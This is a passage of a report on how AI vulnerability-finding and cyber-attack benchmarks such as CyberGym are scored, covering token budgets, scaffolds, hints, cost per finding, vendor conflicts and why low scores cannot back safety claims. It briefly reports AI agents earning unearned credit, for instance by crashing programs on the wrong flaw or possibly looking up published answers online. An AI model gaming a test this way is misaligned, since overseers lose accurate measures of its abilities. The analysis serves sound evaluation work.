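The 121 issues are also not all confirmed vulnerabilities. The models had rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo tested these by trying to demonstrate each one. It confirmed 31 as high severity, found that 11 did less damage than the model had claimed, and could not get the other 13 to work. GLM-5.3 wrote the demonstrations for all three models' findings, so some of those 13 failures may be due to its limits. Agreement between models offered little protection against errors. All three had initially reported the same eight issues, and only one of those survived the filter.

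Echo sells a product that uses several models to search for vulnerabilities, so it benefits from the conclusion that one model isn't enough. A fairer test would give each option the same budget. The Mythos runs cost about $303 and the GLM-5.3 runs about $22, so Echo could have repeated the full set of GLM-5.3 runs about 13 times for the price of one set of Mythos runs. The comparison doesn't show which would have found more vulnerabilities for the same money.

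### Why a token limit lowers scores

Evaluators can also raise the token budget for a single attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that its main measurements understate what models can do. The institute's tasks require models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, so they test more than detection. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

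For these estimates, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It says both choices artificially lower success rates. Without the token limit, recent models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. The limit is useful for tracking progress because it keeps results comparable over time, but it makes them a poor guide to what someone with more money could achieve.

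Raising the token limit can make a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of the best current models from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task is still 12 hours, but even an increase to 12 hours would be large. Progress over the past year looks about 60% faster with the higher limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

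A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. It also penalises configurations that use tokens inefficiently. In the international joint test, for example, some agents needed up to 120 times as many tokens after losing a tool.

### Why extra tokens help some models more than others

Older models often stopped improving early. AISI attributes this to trouble keeping track of what they had done, recovering from mistakes and planning over a long attempt. A model that can't recover from a mistake will use a larger budget to continue in the wrong direction. Newer models handle long attempts better, so they gain more from extra tokens. They also need a scaffold that summarises their earlier work.

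A model may also stop improving because little is left for it to do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report that the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off on a simulated attack on a company network. Sonnet 4.5 apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

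How much a larger token budget helps also depends on the task. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by an average of 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added less than half a point. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, they should help an agent that can run a program and watch for a crash more than one that only reads a function and judges whether it is vulnerable.

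AISI's curves may, however, overstate how much a larger budget helps an agent search a codebase for unknown flaws, because nobody tells such an agent when it has missed one. In AISI's cyber tests, the agents learned whether they had completed the task, so a larger budget also gave them more chances to correct a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Allowing repeated answers raised scores by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they did not.

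Evaluators can also divide a fixed budget among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long. The short attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only about three points on FrontierMath and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller total budgets, splitting lowered scores on these two benchmarks because each attempt ended too soon. The newest models generally gained least from splitting, and some did worse. The comparison didn't include vulnerability detection, but by analogy, short attempts may suit judging single functions, while searching a large codebase may need longer ones.

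### Cost per finding

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposed using it to judge whether a budget is worthwhile. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| Token limit | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 | 2% | $50 |
| Medium | $8 | 40% | $20 |
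| High | $27 | 45% | $60 |

Most attempts under the low limit end before they can succeed, and most of the extra money spent under the high limit goes to attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success on difficult tasks fell and then rose as the budget grew. The medium limit is the most economical in this example, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should still use the high one.

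The measure is less reliable when nobody has confirmed the findings. Wu and colleagues ran other models on the same 8,115 places in Pillow. The last column divides the cost of a run by the number of findings.

| Model | Findings | Cost of one run | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 125 | $71 | $0.57 |
| gpt-5-mini (average of ten runs) | 134 | $161 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | $900 | $7.09 |
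| GPT-5.6 Sol | 121 | $869 | $7.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | $575 | $15.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $330 | $41.25 |

Five runs of gpt-5-mini would cost about $805 and produce about 208 different findings, compared with 127 from a single $900 run of GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that repeating a small model covers more for the same money when the work consists of narrow judgments. This holds for the number of findings, but a model that flagged everything would have the lowest cost per finding. Sonnet 4.6 looks worst on this measure partly because it reported only eight findings. If most of those were real and most of the other models' findings were not, it might be the cheapest once the cost of review is included. A typical gpt-5-mini run cost $161 and found one known vulnerability.

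Higher spending can also increase the number of flaws found. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's programme for scanning important software with Mythos Preview offered up to $100 million in usage credits for its models. Some of the increase in reported vulnerabilities may come from the extra searching this paid for, and earlier models might have found some of the same flaws with a similar budget.

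## Checking whether a reported score supports its claim

In 2025, Anthropic published two CyberGym results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities with a limit of $2 for each one, and 66.7% with 30 attempts at each task and without the $2 limit. In 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, with one attempt at each task. A chart showing 66.7% beside 66.6% would make the models look equally good, although Sonnet 4.5 had 30 times as many attempts.

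### Seven questions

Readers can catch most of these mismatches by asking the questions below in order. Task and hints come first because they determine what the score measures. If an evaluator tested reproduction, the score doesn't support a claim about discovery, whatever the budget was.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which task did the model do, and on how many items? | The score comes from a small or hand-picked subset |
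| What hints did it get? | The model had a description of the flaw, but the claim is about finding unknown flaws |
| Which scaffold and budget did it have? | The evaluator names only the model |
| How many attempts did it get? | One model had a single attempt and another had several |
| What did the grader accept? | Any crash, or any mention of the right function, counted |
| What did the evaluators leave out? | Refusals or failed runs are missing from the total |
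| Who ran the test? | The seller of the winning product also wrote the answer key |

CyberGym scores can come from all 1,507 tasks, a random subset of 300, or ten tasks that the benchmark's creators recommend. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the ten, which were chosen to mix flaws that leading agents usually reproduce with flaws they rarely do. Solving five of the ten would not show that an agent can solve about half of the full benchmark, because the sample is not random and each task changes the score by ten percentage points.

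Hints can change which model scores higher. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues gave agents the triggering input and crash report for each of 615 flaws and asked only for a patch. Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands succeeded on 68.9%, and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex on 58.5%. When the agents had to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 20.7% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 5.4%.

How failed runs are counted can matter as much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, a software fault ruined about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's runs in two of the scaffolds. The gap between the model's best and worst scaffold was 14 points when those runs counted as failures and 28 when they were excluded. On the easier questions, excluding such runs shrank the gap from 13 points to 3.

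### GPT-5's 22.0% and Mythos Preview's 83.1%

Wang and colleagues reported a CyberGym score of 22.0% for GPT-5, and the usual figure for Claude Mythos Preview is 83.1%, which seems to show an enormous advance in less than a year. Both figures are genuine. Anthropic rounds the Mythos Preview score to 0.83 in the system card, its technical report on the model. The more exact figure appears in later comparisons such as *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which warns that comparisons between laboratories are approximate because their scaffolds and settings differ.

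| | GPT-5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Random subset of 300 | All 1,507 |
| Hints | Description of the flaw | Description of the flaw |
| Scaffold | OpenHands | Not named |
| Reasoning | High effort | Thinking mode off, but with a "think" tool |
| Budget | At most 100 steps | Not stated |
| Attempts | One run per task | One run per task |
| Grader | Two-build test | Presumably the same |
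| Exclusions | None reported | None reported |
| Evaluator | The benchmark's creators | The model's developer |

The subset matters least. At a score of 22%, a random sample of 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 points, far smaller than the 61-point gap. Other results for the same models show that the rest of the configuration matters much more. *OpenSage* (2026) lists two higher scores for GPT-5, one in its own scaffold, SageAgent. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds, including NVIDIA's own, NOOA.

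| Model | Configuration | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenHands, minimal effort, 100 steps | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands, high effort, 100 steps | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands, high effort, as listed in *OpenSage* | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | SageAgent, medium effort | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's original settings | 66.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's revised settings | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Crystalline, no network access | 89.6% |
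| GPT-5.5 | Codex, no network access | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with submission instructions, open network | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | NOOA, no network access | 86.8% |

Even a label as specific as "GPT-5 in OpenHands at high effort" describes two results that are 17 points apart. The choice of 300 tasks can't explain a gap that large, so something else must have differed, perhaps the step limit.

Moving GPT-5 from the original set-up to SageAgent accounts for 38 of the 61 points between 22.0% and 83.1%. The remaining 23 points are a rough estimate of how much the change of model contributed. The true figure could be higher if SageAgent would also raise Mythos Preview's score, or lower if Anthropic's set-up would suit GPT-5 even better than SageAgent does. Measuring it would require testing both models in the same configuration.

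Contamination could also account for part of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted 113 flaws in the benchmark that became public after GPT-5's training cutoff. All 1,507 flaws in the benchmark were public by April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the newer model may have trained on material that wasn't in GPT-5's training data. Mythos Preview is probably better at this task by a good margin, but the two scores don't establish a lead anywhere near 61 points.

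Anthropic's system card reports CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's announcement cited the benchmark, on which Mythos Preview led by 16 points, as evidence of a "substantial difference" between the two models. About a week later, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 73.8% after changing the scaffold's settings "to better elicit cyber capability". If Mythos Preview had already used the new settings, its lead was only nine points. If it hadn't, its score might also have risen with them.

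GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 19 points higher when it had both instructions for submitting answers in the required format and an open network, where it could look up a published flaw. Either change could explain the rise. But an agent can score high without looking up answers. NVIDIA's researchers blocked the network for NOOA and searched its run records for signs of cheating, and it still scored 86.8%.

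Comparisons that keep the tasks fixed are easier to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Irregular is also an outside evaluator, although it works closely with the labs whose models it tests.

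### Scores near the ceiling

Microsoft's MDASHv2 has the highest score in NVIDIA's July 2026 comparison, at 95.6%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, mentions several companies that claim over 90%. Differences at this level mean little. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum possible score.

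MDASHv2's score is above that maximum. The estimate may be slightly too low, or the score may include some lucky or undeserved passes, like the 89 wrong-flaw passes that Ding and Wu found in GLM-5.3's run. Epoch AI suspects that even a 95% ceiling is too high, citing Anthropic's finding that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be crashes caused by the wrong flaw. depthfirst reports some wrong-flaw crashes, along with faults in the benchmark, and concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work.

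A high score may partly reflect work done without an AI model. TrendAI, another security company with a top CyberGym entry, says it produced nearly a third of its successful inputs without any AI. Its system also draws on more than 15,500 stored "exploit seeds" from over 180 projects. CyberGym covers 188 projects, so a reader would need to know how much those seeds overlap with the benchmark's answers.

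The model name attached to a score can also be unreliable. NVIDIA's comparison lists 85.6% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, while *Feyospace-v1* gives the same figure for GPT-5.5 Cyber. The difference matters because a specialised security model's score is weak evidence of how well the general model with a similar name performs.

### Semgrep's "3.5x more true positives"

The same questions apply to products. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares the company's Semgrep Multimodal with other ways of searching for vulnerabilities in open-source code. The product uses conventional program analysis to list the places worth examining, such as the addresses at which a web application accepts requests, and then has a model judge each one. For the comparison, Semgrep wrote a detailed prompt that told the models what to look for and how to investigate. It also tested Claude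 Security, Anthropic's scaffold for finding vulnerabilities.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | Cost per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal with Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |
| Detailed prompt with Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security with Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Detailed prompt with GPT-5.5 | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |

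The headline figure is the ratio of the product's 43.5% to the prompt's 12.6%. Both use the same model, so a better model can't explain the difference. But Semgrep spent 2.8 times as much on its own product's search. For every 1,000 flaws in the answer key, the product would find 435 for about $270, and the prompt would find 126 for about $97. Running the prompt two or three times would have made the spending roughly equal and might have found more flaws, unless every run missed the same ones. Semgrep measures how consistent the findings are from run to run but leaves this out of its published table.

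The product would also raise more false alarms, about 192 compared with 50. That is reasonable given that it would find 309 more real flaws, but reviewers would have more findings to check.

The ratio also depends on the quality of the prompt. In earlier tests, Semgrep Multimodal found seven to eight times as many flaws as the model alone. Semgrep then improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall and halved the product's advantage. Semgrep deserves credit for improving the baseline and reporting the effect, but further improvements might shrink the ratio again.

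The answer key is the weakest part of the evidence. Semgrep's researchers compiled it, and the company doesn't say how many flaws it contains or how the researchers found them. Without the number, readers can't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance. If the researchers used program analysis like the product's, the key would contain mostly flaws that the product can detect, much as Snyk's scanner scored 100% against its own findings.

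The results do support the narrower claim that, on the code Semgrep chose, giving the model a complete list of places to examine greatly increased recall with little loss of precision. That fits the earlier tests, in which models did far better with a single function than with a whole file. The results don't show that scaffolds help in general, since Claude Security found no more than the prompt did and cost almost 100 times as much per real flaw.

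### When a score is a lower bound

Evaluators often call a measured score a lower bound on what a model can do. According to Starace, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, does so because better elicitation can make a very large difference. It spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. Anthropic's system card also describes Mythos Preview's scores on outside tests as a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit.

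Reproducing a flaw proves that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, a better scaffold or more tokens might have helped. The model's ability in the best possible configuration must therefore be at least as great as in the configuration tested.

That reasoning is sound, but it concerns successes the model earned. A score can also include credit it didn't earn, so the correct statement is

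Ability in the best configuration ≥ Score − Unearned credit

The lower bound for GLM-5.3's CyberGym run is therefore the 79% that remained after Ding and Wu's corrections, not the original 85%. It would be lower still if the model had memorised some of the answers in training or found them online, because those answers don't show what it can do with unfamiliar code.

Hints cause a different problem by changing which ability the score measures. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of CyberGym's flaws when it had descriptions of them and a $2 limit. In CyberGym-E2E, with $10 per task but no descriptions, it found and fixed the recorded flaw in 2.3% of tasks. The two tests used different scaffolds, and the second also required a patch, so the missing descriptions don't explain the whole drop. But 28.9% isn't a lower bound on how often the model can find a particular flaw without a description.

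The same limit applies to easy test environments. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, and does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

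Chance can also push a score above the model's true success rate. A lucky run on a few tasks still shows that the model can do those tasks, but the score may be higher than the model would get on similar tasks, especially if the evaluators report the best of several runs.

### Low scores and claims of safety

A low score can't support a laboratory's or government's claim that a model is safe to release, because even a perfectly measured score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. GPT-5 scored 7.7% on CyberGym with minimal reasoning, and the same model later scored 60.2%. A safety claim also has to cover attackers, who may have more resources than the evaluators. Anthropic points out in its report on Sonnet 4.5 that real attackers are rarely limited to $2 per attempt.

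A claim that a model can't do something needs evidence of an upper bound. For example, evaluators might show that several strong scaffolds fail, and that the score levels off well below the benchmark's ceiling as the token budget grows. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the results didn't show where its limit was.

The cause of a failure also matters. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before the industrial equipment, so the institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such systems. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, using the stronger version that Anthropic released to selected partners in April. Some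 earlier tests had used a preliminary version. The later success therefore shows that a safety claim based on one version may not apply to the version people actually get, but it doesn't prove that the preliminary version could have completed the attack with better elicitation.

Safeguards can lower a score too. Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training and also released it with filters that block some requests. A low score applies to every user if the model lacks the ability, but a low score caused by filters doesn't apply to users whom Anthropic exempts from them or to anyone who gets around them.

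Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Published research often describes weaker AI than the best available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. Starace reports their main result, that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. These are index points, so adding 11 percentage points to a paper's result would not correct it. The audit also measures how far published claims lag behind frontier conditions, not how much a better scaffold would help a given model.

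Starace's experiment suggests that no fixed correction would work. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's score varied by up to 28 points across scaffolds and GPT-5.5's by only 6, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Some of the variation may come from web tools, which were different in one of the scaffolds. Rankings may be more dependable than scores. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the order of the configurations stayed stable even though their scores were hard to predict. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but a safety decision depends on what a model can do.

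### Benchmark gains and results in the field

Results from real software avoid some of these problems but introduce others. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed such results alongside benchmark scores to judge whether Mythos Preview was a major advance. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. However, most of these benchmarks test exploitation, and Epoch AI found none for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that could still distinguish the best models.

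To assess vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI looked at public vulnerability records from 21 organisations. The number of high-severity and critical entries was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026, when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also gave the partners usage credits for the search. If the organisations spent four times as much on searching as before, an older model with the same yield per dollar would have produced a 300% rise, which is larger than the one in May. The records don't include spending, so they can't be used to tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the extra money.

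Epoch AI also considered curl, where Mythos Preview found only one confirmed vulnerability. The project's developers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and Epoch AI thinks the result suggests that those tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. That may be true of curl, but curl is unusually well checked, so the result is weak evidence about other software.

The review concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery on a fixed budget is uncertain. It suggests the model's main strengths in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. Garrity has since found that maintainers rated far fewer of the findings as high or critical than Claude did, which weakens the case for its judgment of severity. Claude may still judge severity better than earlier models, but showing this would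 require comparing its ratings with theirs.

The review's closest thing to a fixed test of discovery is a private Anthropic benchmark in which models must find flaws and then exploit them, with partial credit for causing a crash. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The 15-point difference suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, but outsiders can't check the tasks, and a crash doesn't show that the flaw was new or serious.
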